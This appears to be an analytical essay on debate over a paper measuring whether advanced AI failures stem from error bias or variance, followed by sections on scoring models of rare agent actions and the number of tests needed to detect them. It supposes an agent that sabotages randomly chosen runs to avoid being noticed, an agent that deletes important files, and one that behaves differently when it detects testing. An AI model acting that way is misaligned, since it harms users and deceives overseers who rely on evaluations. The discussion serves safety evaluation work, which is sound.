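Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence is only a ratio. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent while making almost no mistakes, and a broken program that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. He adds that the small networks in the experiment had a large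 bias because they lacked ability, so their results don't show what a capable system with a wrong goal would do.

Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, answered that a system like the one in the first example would be much safer than one whose errors are mostly bias, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between runs. He agreed that the relationship with size is complex, but called the relationship with task length extremely robust. In his view, developers are working to reduce total error, and the open question is what the remaining failures will look like. A reply to RobertM on the paper's behalf conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, since the study measured only whether errors agree across runs, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety.

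*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the result about length. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers seem justified than a short one can. If so, errors after long reasoning would vary more because of the questions, and we would learn little about the models. Comparing runs on the same question, as Hägele and colleagues did, doesn't rule this out. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

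High variance doesn't rule out a deliberate plan either. Suppose an agent sabotages a task in one run out of 100, choosing the run at random to avoid being noticed. If we count sabotage as 1 and success as 0, the error is 0.01, the squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099. The agent's error-incoherence is 99%, although every failure serves the same goal. Sohl-Dickstein's claim that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, is right for an agent that sabotages the same task every time but not for one that picks its runs at random.

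### When a rough model is good enough

How accurate a model needs to be depends on the decision it is for. A shop deciding how much stock to order needs only the total effect of a price cut. A model can predict a 5% rise in sales very well without predicting who will buy more, because individual errors in opposite directions cancel out. They don't cancel if the shop has to decide which customers to send a discount, or if all the errors have the same cause.

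Accuracy is much harder to measure for rare actions. Suppose an AI agent deletes important files in 1% of its tasks, and a model of the agent puts the chance at 0.1%. Measured by squared error against a naive guess of 50%, the model is 99.97% complete. But over 10,000 tasks it predicts 10 deletions, when there will be about 100. Scoring the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each outcome penalizes the mistake more, but the model is still about 98% complete. A modeller who cares about deletions has to score the predictions of deletions separately.

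Detecting rare behaviours takes many runs. An agent that deletes files in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of deleting none in 300 independent tests. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the modeller needs about 30,000 tests without a deletion. These results apply only to situations like those in the tests, and an agent that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere.
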